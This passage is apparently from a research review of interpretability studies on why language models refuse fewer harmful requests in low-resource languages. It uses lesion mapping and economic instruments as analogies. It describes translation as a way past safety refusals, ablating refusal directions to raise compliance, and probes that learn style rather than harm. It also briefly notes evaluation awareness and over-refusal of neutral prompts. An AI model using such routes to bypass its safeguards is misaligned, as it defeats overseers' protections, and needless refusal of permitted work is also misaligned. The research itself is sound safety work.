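Lesci and colleagues used difference-in-differences to measure memorisation in Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the training data and saved copies of each model throughout training. The researchers scored about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points during the first pass through the data. Larger models memorised more and retained the text for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the pass, models had forgotten many of the early texts and remembered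 the most recent ones best. The pattern of memorisation in a model with 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in the largest one.

A direct experiment on forgetting supports the same conclusion. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes pairs of training runs that were bit-for-bit identical until one run in each pair received an injected example. By the final step, the difference in loss (prediction error) between the two runs was no longer detectable.

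Both quasi-experimental studies treat strings or texts within one training run as separate units. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) warns that such designs suffer from interference between units. For example, training on one text can improve a model's predictions for similar held-out texts, and subtracting that improvement would make memorisation look smaller than it is.

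Like Angrist's work on the draft lottery, both studies started with a known cause and a known rule for assigning it. The rule was the vocabulary cutoff in one study and the shuffling of the training data in the other. Neurologists who study brain damage start from the outcome, as someone investigating a refusal does. They see what a patient can no longer do and have to work out which part of the damage is responsible.

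### From damage to function

Brain scans can show which areas are active during a task, but an active area may not be necessary for it. Brain damage provides stronger evidence, because if people lose an ability after losing an area, the area was probably necessary for that ability.

*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* illustrates this inference with the patient H.M. After surgeons removed part of his brain, mainly the hippocampus, he became severely impaired at forming new memories. Researchers concluded that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in forming them. The article calls this approach "only quasi-experimental" because the patient may have had other problems before the damage.

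A brain lesion, or area of damage, resembles an ablation that no researcher designed. Most evidence from lesions now comes from lesion-deficit mapping in large groups of stroke patients. Researchers align every patient's scan to a standard brain and divide it into voxels, which are small cubes of tissue. For each voxel, they test whether a deficit is more common among patients with damage there than among those without it. The voxels that pass the test form a map of where the impaired function is supposed to lie.

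This voxel-by-voxel test works only if damage to one voxel is independent of damage to the others, which isn't true in a stroke. A blocked artery damages the tissue it supplies, so voxels along the same branch tend to be damaged together, whatever their functions.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, explain how this can move a function to the wrong place. Suppose damage to any part of area A causes a deficit, and neighbouring area B plays no role. Strokes in this region hit different parts of A, but always hit B as well. With invented numbers for 20 patients who have the deficit and 20 who don't, the damage might look like this:

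| Area | Damaged in patients with the deficit | Damaged in patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Left half of A | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Right half of A | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| B | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

B predicts the deficit perfectly, while each half of A misses half the cases. The map therefore shows the strongest association at B, even though B doesn't cause the deficit.

### How far the map can move

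Mah and colleagues measured the size of this error using scans of 581 stroke patients. Nobody knows the true location of most functions, so they combined real lesions with simulated deficits. They chose one voxel, pretended it alone controlled some ability, and labelled a patient as impaired if the lesion covered it. Then they ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the cluster it identified. Across 90,469 voxels, the average error was 15.7 mm, enough to move a function into a different lobe.

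In these simulations, the cluster always contained the true voxel, so the error came from treating the cluster's centre as the location. Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* that such distances depend heavily on the size of the cluster. But Mah and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation, in which a deficit usually followed damage to at least a fifth of a Brodmann area, one of the standard divisions of the cortex. The average error was 15.9 mm measured from the cluster's centre and 15.2 mm measured from its most significant voxel, so cluster size can't be the whole explanation. *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour*, a separate study of language loss after stroke, found very similar distances.

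The errors also had a consistent direction, broadly following the branches of the arteries. Adding patients therefore doesn't shrink them as it would random errors, and a second study of stroke patients will tend to have the same errors as the first.

Mah and colleagues linked this problem to a dispute about spatial neglect, a condition in which patients fail to attend to one side of space. Some evidence pointed to two separate areas, while another lesion study pointed to a third, the superior temporal gyrus. When Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that depended on either of the first two areas, the standard analysis placed it in the superior temporal gyrus. This shows that the third area could appear on the map without playing any part in neglect, although it doesn't prove that the first two cause it.

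### Can better statistics separate the damage?

Mah and colleagues proposed analysing all voxels jointly, so that the method could learn which ones tend to be damaged together. In their neglect simulation, this recovered both true areas. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues, 2024) also found that joint methods did better than those that analyse each voxel separately, but it used the same 581 patients and shared an author with the earlier study. Other simulations have found that joint methods misplace functions about as badly as separate analyses do.

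The largest recent test suggests a trade-off between reporting fewer false voxels and finding the target. Moore and colleagues ran 384,780 simulated analyses on scans from 959 stroke survivors. When a voxel-by-voxel analysis found anything, an average of 96.2% of the voxels it identified lay outside the true target. The targets were spheres about 2 cm across, so some overshoot was likely. Even the best design averaged 84%. In matched comparisons, a joint method had a slightly smaller share of false voxels (93.6% versus 98.5%), but its results were less likely to touch the target at all (44.2% versus 52.7%).

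Adjusting for lesion size is another common remedy, and the evidence on it is mixed. Nachev (2014) argues in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* that it makes the error worse because size depends on location. For example, lesions that reach the cortex are usually larger, so the adjustment biases the results against cortical areas. In *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology*, Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2026) simulated deficits that depended only on lesion location. Adjusting for lesion size cut the median number of significant voxels from 584 to 11 without raising the proportion that were correct. Moore and colleagues, however, got better results from a milder adjustment, which divides each patient's damage score by the square root of the lesion's size.

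Some researchers look for networks instead of single areas, since lesions in different places can cause the same symptom. Lesion network mapping takes each patient's lesion, looks up which areas are normally connected to it in healthy brains, and averages the results across patients. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, found that this produces similar networks for conditions as different as addiction and migraine. When they moved the lesions from one study to random places, the new maps still closely matched the original, with median correlations of 0.75 and 0.84 for two ways of randomising. The maps match because the method adds up rows of the same table of connections, so the result mostly reflects which areas are well connected in general.

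Siddiqi, who defends the method, responds in The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that his group's tests for specificity account for the overlap. František Váša, a neuroscientist outside the dispute, takes a middle position because he thinks the critique does not rule out that the maps contain some information about particular conditions.

### When differences inside a model travel together

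Translating a harmful request changes many activations at once, so a model that answers it is more like a stroke patient than a patient with one precise cut. Suppose translation weakens a harmfulness signal in different components for different requests, and also changes a language signal in the same way every time. Even if the language signal has no effect on refusal, it will separate refusals from compliances better than any single part of the harmfulness signal, just as area B predicted the deficit better than either half of A. A difference in means would mix the two signals into one direction. The failure therefore narrows the cause only to the whole set of differences, and the most conspicuous of them may be irrelevant to refusal.

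Adding more translated requests would only make this wrong answer look more certain. Analysing all the components together can help if the sample includes runs in which one signal appears without the other. But Mah and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical method can identify the true cause from data in which an irrelevant variable predicts the outcome better. Using coarser units doesn't solve the problem either. Nachev objects that large brain regions hide the error within their boundaries, and naming a whole layer as the site of a failure could hide it in the same way.

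Model researchers have an advantage over neurologists, who can't repair area A while leaving B damaged. In the example, a researcher could restore the language signal alone and see that the model still answers, then restore the harmfulness signal and see the refusal return. Patching the whole bundle would also bring back the refusal but wouldn't show which part was responsible.

Researchers could also test a method for locating refusal the way Mah and colleagues tested lesion mapping. They would choose a component, label each run by whether that component's activation passes some threshold, and check whether the method finds the component from these made-up labels. The dispute over network mapping suggests also applying the method to runs paired at random. If it identifies the same components as it did for real failures, it has probably found something about the model in general.

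## What has the gap between languages shown about refusal?

Several research groups have looked inside models to find out why they refuse fewer harmful requests in some languages than in others. They studied similar failures, in some cases with the same models and the same translated requests, but they disagree about whether the models fail to represent the harm or represent it without acting on it. There is also evidence that small models sometimes don't understand the request.

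### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the English instructions that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 other languages. Their data set, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test requests in each of the 14 languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B complied less often in most languages, but still complied with 56.6% in Yoruba.

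Models seem to share one refusal mechanism across these languages. Removing the English refusal direction sharply raised compliance in other languages too. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, raising compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refused. The directions for different languages were also roughly parallel. The failures therefore probably depend on how well a request triggers the shared mechanism, rather than on separate mechanisms that were learned badly.

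Yoruba was a partial exception. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions computed from Yoruba also transferred poorly to most other languages.

Wang and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which for a single request is

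s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here a is the average distance from the request's activation to those of other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless, and b is the average distance to those of the opposite kind. The average score is near 1 when the two kinds form tight clusters far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. English scored highest in all three models, but the rest of the pattern is less tidy:

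| Language | Llama: compliance | Llama: separation | Qwen: compliance | Qwen: separation | Gemma: compliance | Gemma: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

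In Llama and Qwen, harmful and harmless requests are better separated in Yoruba than in German, yet refusal is far worse in Yoruba. Gemma is the only model in which the language with the worst separation also has the worst refusal. Wang and colleagues respond that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster, which raises the silhouette score even though the cluster lies close to the harmless one. If so, the score is a poor test of their explanation.

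Most of this evidence compares harmful requests with harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also used the natural contrast between failures and successes. In each of six languages, they computed the difference in means between harmful requests that the model had answered and those it had refused. Removing this difference from the answered requests made the model refuse at least 75% of them. Adding it to the refused requests made the model comply with 20 to 100% of them, depending on the model and language.

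The difference between failures and successes can therefore control refusal. However, some of the averages may rest on very few failures, since 3.5% of 572 German requests is only 20. The comparison is also within each language, between answered and refused Korean requests for example, so it doesn't explain why refusal works less well in Korean than in English. The six languages did not include Yoruba, where the gap is widest.

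### Separated but shifted

A model can separate harmful from harmless requests and still fail to refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever a request scores above 6 along a harmfulness direction:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8 to 10 | 1 to 3 |
| Swahili | 4 to 5 | −2 to 0 |

A researcher reading these scores could sort the Swahili requests perfectly, but the model would refuse none of them. Aziz and colleagues argue that something like this happens in real models. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each had more than 1% of the archive, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six low-resource languages each had less than 0.1%. The middle group's average refusal rate was 78.9%, much closer to the high-resource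 group's rate than to the low-resource group's.

They first checked how often the models refused harmless requests. In low-resource languages, the average was 9.8%, compared with 43.9% for harmful requests. Refusal was therefore still related to harm in these languages overall, though not in some cases. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, and 43.5% and 39.8% in Yoruba.

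Aziz and colleagues then computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusal of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

Next they scored requests in the low-resource languages along the same direction, without adjusting it. They reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even for the weakest. It was high even in some languages where the model refused few harmful requests. At least some information about harmfulness is therefore present when refusal fails, which rules out the simplest version of the "not represented" explanation.

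AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be 1 for both languages in the invented example. Aziz and colleagues had to look at the scores themselves to find a shift. In all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. When the researchers used the direction as a classifier, they could often correct for this with one or two harmful and harmless requests from the new language, which gave a much better threshold than the one learned from high-resource languages.

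A lower score might still be unrelated to the failures. Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding the direction to the activations in increasing amounts. Refusals returned in many low-resource settings, but reaching peak refusal took a larger addition than in high-resource languages. We would expect this if the shift keeps requests below the level that triggers refusal. The returning refusals also show that the later parts of the mechanism can still respond in these languages.

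However, they don't always respond. In a further experiment, a classifier decided whether each request was harmful, and the method added the direction if it was and removed it if it wasn't. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures occurred because the classifier missed the harm. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier had flagged the request and the method had added the direction. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests but Qwen still failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests. A low harmfulness score can't fully explain Qwen's failures on flagged requests, because the method had already raised the score.

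### When a reply is neither a refusal nor an answer

All these refusal rates rely on GPT-4o-mini, which Aziz and colleagues used to judge the replies. People checked its judgements by labelling 600 replies in low-resource languages, with the help of English translations, and agreed with it on 92.5% (Cohen's kappa 0.79). The model counted 146 refusals and the people counted 127, so the true refusal rate in these languages is probably a little lower than reported. This overcounting would make the gap between languages look smaller than it is, unless the model overcounted refusals in high-resource languages at least as much, which this check did not cover.

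The audit doesn't show what the other replies contained. The judge was told to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals, and the human raters used the same criterion. A model that had lost its command of Amharic would therefore have a low refusal rate on both harmful and harmless requests, even if it gave no harmful help.

Small models may give non-harmful answers because they have trouble with the language rather than because they refuse. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to read harmful goals in several languages and summarise them in English. The models recovered 99.2% of the goals written in English but only 10.0 to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. Of 200 non-harmful answers these models gave in Chinese and Hindi, the paper classed 40.0% as real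 refusals and attributed 51.5% to problems with the language. Larger models did better, and refusals were the largest group of their non-harmful answers in every language.

Poor comprehension can't explain every failure, though. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report that Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. A model may also recognise enough words to identify a request as harmful even if it can't summarise it.

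### Does readable harm mean recognised harm?

If a few words associated with harm are enough to raise the harmfulness score, a high AUC doesn't show that the model represents the purpose of the request. The problem is worse when harmful and harmless requests come from different collections, as in PolyRefuse, because the collections also differ in phrasing.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes trained on collections of this kind, including some that PolyRefuse draws on. They rewrote harmful requests to be about something harmless while keeping their grammatical form, and the probes labelled 63 to 92% of the rewrites as malicious. When they then paraphrased the rewrites to change their form as well, the probes labelled most of them as harmless. The probes had learned the style of the requests more than their harmfulness.

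Translation may carry some of that style into Swahili or Khmer, so part of the AUC that Aziz and colleagues report could come from phrasing. Removing their direction also suppresses refusal, which is more than a typical probe shows. But this doesn't entirely answer the objection, since the models may refuse partly because of phrasing.

Oppong and colleagues reached a nearly opposite result in four African languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also rewrote them to suit local culture. For each language, the researchers computed the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, d, and compared it with the English refusal direction, r:

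retained share = (r · d) / (r · r).

The share is 100% if harmful and harmless requests are as far apart along r in the new language as they are in English. For the direct translations, it was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

The AUC can be high even when the share is small, because a small difference between the groups is enough to separate them if scores within each group hardly vary. But in six of the 12 combinations the share was negative, meaning that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. These include Amharic in Llama, and Amharic and Swahili in Qwen. Aziz and colleagues found results well above chance for the same languages in the same model families.

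The two studies used different requests and derived their directions differently. Oppong and colleagues used only English and layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer where ablation had the most effect. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study shows which do. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and warn that models split Amharic into so many tokens that the activations may be distorted before any safety mechanism acts.

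Because the direct translations and the local versions gave nearly identical differences in means, Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't pass them to the refusal mechanism. But the similarity shows only that the models treated two versions of a harmful question alike, which they might also do if they had encoded only its subject.

### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

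Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, reduced the problem of phrasing by pairing each of 100 harmful requests with a closely matched harmless one. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the main Indian languages, and translated the pairs into five of those languages. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks (experts) and send each token through only a few.

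The researchers computed two directions. The harm direction came from comparing harmful requests with their harmless twins. In the middle of the network, it was nearly the same in every language, with a similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The refusal direction came from comparing runs that ended in refusal with runs that ended in compliance, at the point where the model gave its verdict. This is again a natural contrast. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every layer, with similarities no larger than 0.10. (Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles, so this shows that they have little in common, not that they work against each other.)

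In this model, the harm signal seems to produce a refusal gradually, as the model writes. When the researchers added the harm direction at one layer during a single pass through the network, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. When they added it at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases.

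Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the language gap is not a failure to detect harm. The shared direction supports this, but the weaker signal in the Indian languages fits it less well. The harm direction had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, so harmful and harmless requests were a third or more closer together in those languages than in English. This weaker signal along a shared direction is close to what Aziz and colleagues describe.

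Their proposed cause lies later in the network. In each layer, they picked the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a request was harmful. The overlap between the English set and the sets for Indian languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43 in the middle of the network and 0.03 in the last layer, about what chance would give. The model may therefore recognise harm in the same way in each language but rely on different experts to turn it into a refusal. They call this a candidate mechanism, which is fair, because they didn't show that changing the experts closes the gap. A model's last layers also choose words in a particular language, which could reduce the overlap for reasons unrelated to refusal.

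*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also places the fault in the route from recognizing harm to refusing. The researchers looked for individual units that help produce refusals, then linked these across layers into "safety pathways". English and nine other languages shared some of these pathways. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the activations on the shared pathways with their averages from harmless requests raised the rate of harmful answers in non-English languages from 32.5% to 91.7%. Doing the same to random pathways of equal size barely changed the rate (32.3%).

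This is good evidence that refusals in other languages depend on components shared with English. Miao and colleagues also infer that harmful requests in those languages get past refusal because they bypass the shared pathways. The experiment doesn't show this, since disabling a component can show that refusals depend on it, but not why a model failed to refuse a different request. Their finding that languages with a larger overlap with English had higher rates of refusal is more relevant, but it is an association across nine languages.

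The mechanism may also differ from model to model. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Their safety features were the ones that best predicted whether the model's reply would be harmful. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, these pointed in similar directions to the features that mark the prompt's language, while in Gemma the two kinds stayed largely separate. Disabling the safety features also changed the language of some replies, so an intervention meant to change only refusal can change language as well. Gemma also had the smallest language gap of the three models Aziz and colleagues tested, but three models are too few to show that the two findings are related.

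### Directions from languages that rarely refuse

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, so it was hard to tell whether its poor transfer was typical of such languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5-14B on them. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

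When a model already complies with 92% of requests, removing a refusal direction can't raise compliance by much. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room each ablation used up:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

The English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, which is only seven points but gives a Δ of 0.89. In Bashkir, its Δ was 0.81. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had much weaker effects in English, with Δs of 0.01 and 0.30. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language.

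That claim is somewhat too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a Δ of 0.63. Some of the most extreme values also come from languages where compliance had little room to rise. The Bashkir direction has a Δ of −1.30 on Bashkir itself, but compliance fell by only 16 points.

The asymmetry may come more from how researchers compute a refusal direction than from how the model refuses. The English direction mixes refusal with harm, as Arditi and colleagues' direction did. In Tajik, the model answers nearly all the harmful requests, so the difference in means captures little refusal. The Tajik direction would be weak even if the model used the same refusal mechanism in both languages.

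This would also help explain why the similarity between two directions did not predict their effects. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir and English directions were almost at right angles, yet adding the English direction to Bashkir requests lowered compliance from 88% to 41%. The English direction can act on the refusal mechanism when the model processes a Bashkir request, regardless of which direction separates harmful from harmless Bashkir requests. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction resembled the English one more closely in later layers, and the Tajik direction in earlier ones. A comparison at one fixed layer can therefore miss a similarity in another.

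Ivanova's results support the weak-separation account better than Wang and colleagues' figures did. The silhouette scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir, and their order nearly matches that of the refusal rates. But the results cover only one model and five languages, and all the non-English texts are machine translations.

### Where the accounts conflict

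Much of the disagreement disappears if refusal happens in stages, since each account concerns a different link in the chain:

```
model understands the request
        |
        v
model represents it as harmful
        |
        v
the harm signal is strong enough to trigger refusal
        |
        v
later layers turn the signal into a refusal
```

A small model may fail at the first step in the chain and a larger one at a later step. Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that models of similar size differ too, since raising the harmfulness score led to refusal for most flagged requests in Gemma but often did not in Qwen. The late divergence that Kompella and Mahajan describe could be one reason a higher score sometimes fails to produce a refusal, though they observed it in other models.

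Weak separation and a downward shift can also occur together. If translation lowers the scores of harmful requests but not harmless ones, the two groups move closer together and the harmful requests fall below the threshold. A lower harmfulness score is itself a change in what the model represents, so the title *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* separates action from representation too sharply. The paper's text makes the more careful claim that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures.

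Aziz and colleagues find that the harm signal seen in high-resource languages is also present in Amharic and Swahili, while Oppong and colleagues find that it is mostly absent. Running both measures on the same requests, models and layers would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or from the methods.

### What the failures show without intervention

Researchers had to compare languages to discover that harmful requests score lower in low-resource languages, and that the scores still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. But the comparison could not show that the score affects refusal. Both that conclusion and the conclusion that different languages share a refusal mechanism depend entirely on experiments that removed and added the direction.

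Researchers computed most of the directions from a comparison they designed between harmful and harmless requests. Two studies instead computed a refusal direction from actual failures and successes, with different results. Wang and colleagues' direction controlled refusal in six languages, while Kompella and Mahajan's produced a refusal in at most one of five attempts, even though their harm direction worked well. Their refusal direction may reflect what the model does after deciding to refuse, not what causes the decision. It may also have failed by chance, given so few attempts.

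Neither the contrast nor the interventions show how much of the language gap the lower score accounts for. Aziz and colleagues' classifier and steering method raised refusal of harmful requests by 23.3 points, or 53% of the 44-point gap between high- and low-resource languages. That 53% isn't the share due to the lower score, because the method added roughly the whole distance between harmless and harmful scores in high-resource languages to each flagged request, which is probably more than the request had lost in translation, and did nothing for harmful requests that the classifier missed. Every translated request in PolyRefuse has an English original, so a closer test would set each one's score to that of its original and count how many refusals return. Even then, the remaining gap could come from anything else that changes with the language.

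## Does changing the language change only the mechanism under study?

The 44-point refusal gap between high- and low-resource languages would measure the effect of a weaker harm signal only if language affected refusal through that signal alone. This condition, called the exclusion restriction, almost certainly fails. Translating a request also changes how many tokens the model reads, how well it understands them, which language it has to write in, and how accurately a judge can label the reply. How much this matters depends on the size of these other effects. Economists have faced the same problem with weather, which they often use as an instrument.

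### What else does the weather change?

A prominent 2004 study, which Jed Friedman summarises in the World Bank's *Economy, conflict, and rain revisited*, used rainfall as an instrument to estimate how economic growth affects civil conflict in sub-Saharan Africa. Rain seems well suited to this in farming regions because it changes people's incomes and nobody controls it. The study estimated that a fall in growth of five percentage points made conflict 12 points more likely the following year. This estimate is correct only if rain affects conflict solely through the economy, but heavy rain can also cut off roads and keep crowds at home.

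In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon searched systematically for such second paths, reviewing 289 studies and finding 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Each could give weather another route to the outcome. Some of these routes may be too weak to matter, but Mellon found in a sensitivity analysis that many were strong enough to overturn published results.

In studies of conflict, some researchers use rain to estimate the effect of income, while *The Effects of Weather-Induced Migration on Sons of the Soil Riots* (2015) uses weather in migrants' home areas to estimate the effect of migration on riots in India. If bad weather both lowers incomes and makes people move, neither approach can attribute the whole effect of weather to the one cause it studies. In *Piranhas in the rain*, which discusses an earlier version of Mellon's review, the statistician Andrew Gelman concluded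 that anyone who believes one such study has to doubt the others. He added that the underlying effects may well be real, but that the estimates are not as simple as people have been taught.

Gallen and Raymond (2021), in *Broken Instruments*, found the same pattern beyond weather. They collected about 960 economics papers that used instruments and identified six groups of overused instruments, including weather, religion and family make-up. Together these appeared in 317 articles.

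Gallen and Raymond show that controlling for every variable other studies have linked to the instrument can introduce bias where there was none. In their example, one study uses the mix of siblings to estimate how family size affects a child's risk of death in adulthood, and another uses it to study how far the child later moves. If intelligence affects both survival and moving, people from large and small families who moved equally far will tend to differ in intelligence. Controlling for distance moved therefore creates a false link between family size and survival.

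### Language as an overused instrument

Researchers have compared languages to study refusal, factual recall, whether models behave differently when tested (*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026)) and how readily they spread false claims (*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026)). Any internal difference between languages that one of these studies finds is a possible second path by which language could affect the outcomes in the others. This is weaker than direct evidence that language changes more than the mechanism under study in a way that matters, because the difference is a problem only if it affects the outcome by a route that bypasses that mechanism.

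Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, come close to showing a complete second path from language to refusal. They computed an "assistant" direction in Qwen3-32B separately for 31 languages by subtracting the average activation during role-play from the average activation when the model answered as its usual self. Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two independent English runs. In lower-resource languages, the model's default state also lay further from the assistant end of the English direction. These trends remained when the researchers controlled for token count.

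The assistant direction also affects harmful compliance. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests in nine languages with an instruction to play a harmful character. Without steering, the model gave useful help with the harmful request 51.1% of the time. Steering towards the assistant end cut this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. Language therefore changes a state that affects what the model agrees to do. The effect may be smaller for requests that don't ask for role-play. Steering towards the assistant may also strengthen the harm signal, in which case the assistant state and the harm signal are steps on the same causal path.

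Harmless prompts allow a check like the one Angrist and Krueger made with college graduates, whose schooling the leaving age did not affect. If changing the language affects refusal only by hiding harm, it should not change how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Yet *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of these refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The paper suggests that particular English wordings triggered the refusals, which would be a second way for language to affect refusal. But GPT-5.2 may have misclassified the English prompts as harmful, in which case the harm signal could still explain the difference. Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language.

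### Where the other paths enter

Language can affect the result at four points:

```
language ---+-----------------+------------------+------------------+
            |                 |                  |                  |
            v                 v                  v                  v
     request as read --> harm signal --> wording of reply --> judge's label
```

The effect under study is that of language on the harm signal. If language also affects the wording of the reply or the judge's label, those effects bypass the signal and violate the exclusion restriction. Effects on how the model reads the request are less clear-cut. If a poor translation lowers refusal only by lowering the harm signal, the restriction still holds, but the low signal no longer shows a fault in the model, because a request that has become milder in translation should get a lower score.

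**Translation quality.** Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, had a language model label prompts as harmful or benign in English and 11 other languages, without seeing the other versions. Of the prompts it called harmful in English, it called 6.7% benign after translation. Translation probably caused only part of this change, because the model agreed with the original labels on just 88.7% of the English prompts. Its accuracy on the translations was at most 3.5 points lower. Some of the translations (1.2%) were still in English. None of the 11 languages is as poorly resourced as Amharic or Yoruba, for which translation may well be worse.

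Changing the language also changes the number of tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) reports that a sentence in a low-resource language generally needs several times as many tokens as its English equivalent. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models in five subjects and found that more tokens per word went with lower accuracy in all 50 combinations, though only 12 of these results remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra tokens or the lack of training text caused the errors. Longer texts are also more likely to reach length limits. Al Sahili and colleagues gave every reply the same token limit and found that it cut off more of the non-English ones.

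Changing the language may also affect comprehension. In another experiment, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* kept harmful requests in English and changed only the language of a web page the model had to use. In an audit of closed models' answers, 49.1% were refusals when the page was in English and 43.2% when it was translated, but 9.0% of the answers on translated pages cited difficulties with the language. The models may therefore have cited language difficulties in some cases where they would otherwise have refused. Other abilities can decline too. On a set of mathematics problems, Al Sahili and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 44% in English to 24% in Arabic.

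Models usually reply in the language of the request, so most comparisons change the input and output languages together. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking models to translate or summarise 100 disturbing passages from Swiss court rulings. Llama 3.3 refused 1.9% of translations into German and 13.6% of translations into French. The passages described the same crimes in both cases, so their content can't explain the difference.

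The language of the instruction also mattered. Llama and GPT-OSS refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language of the output. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) crossed English and Norwegian prompts with English and Norwegian replies. Three models declined a question about the ethics of genetically modifying humans only when the prompt was in Norwegian, whichever language they had to answer in. This result comes from a single question, but the crossed design is a good way to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reply's.

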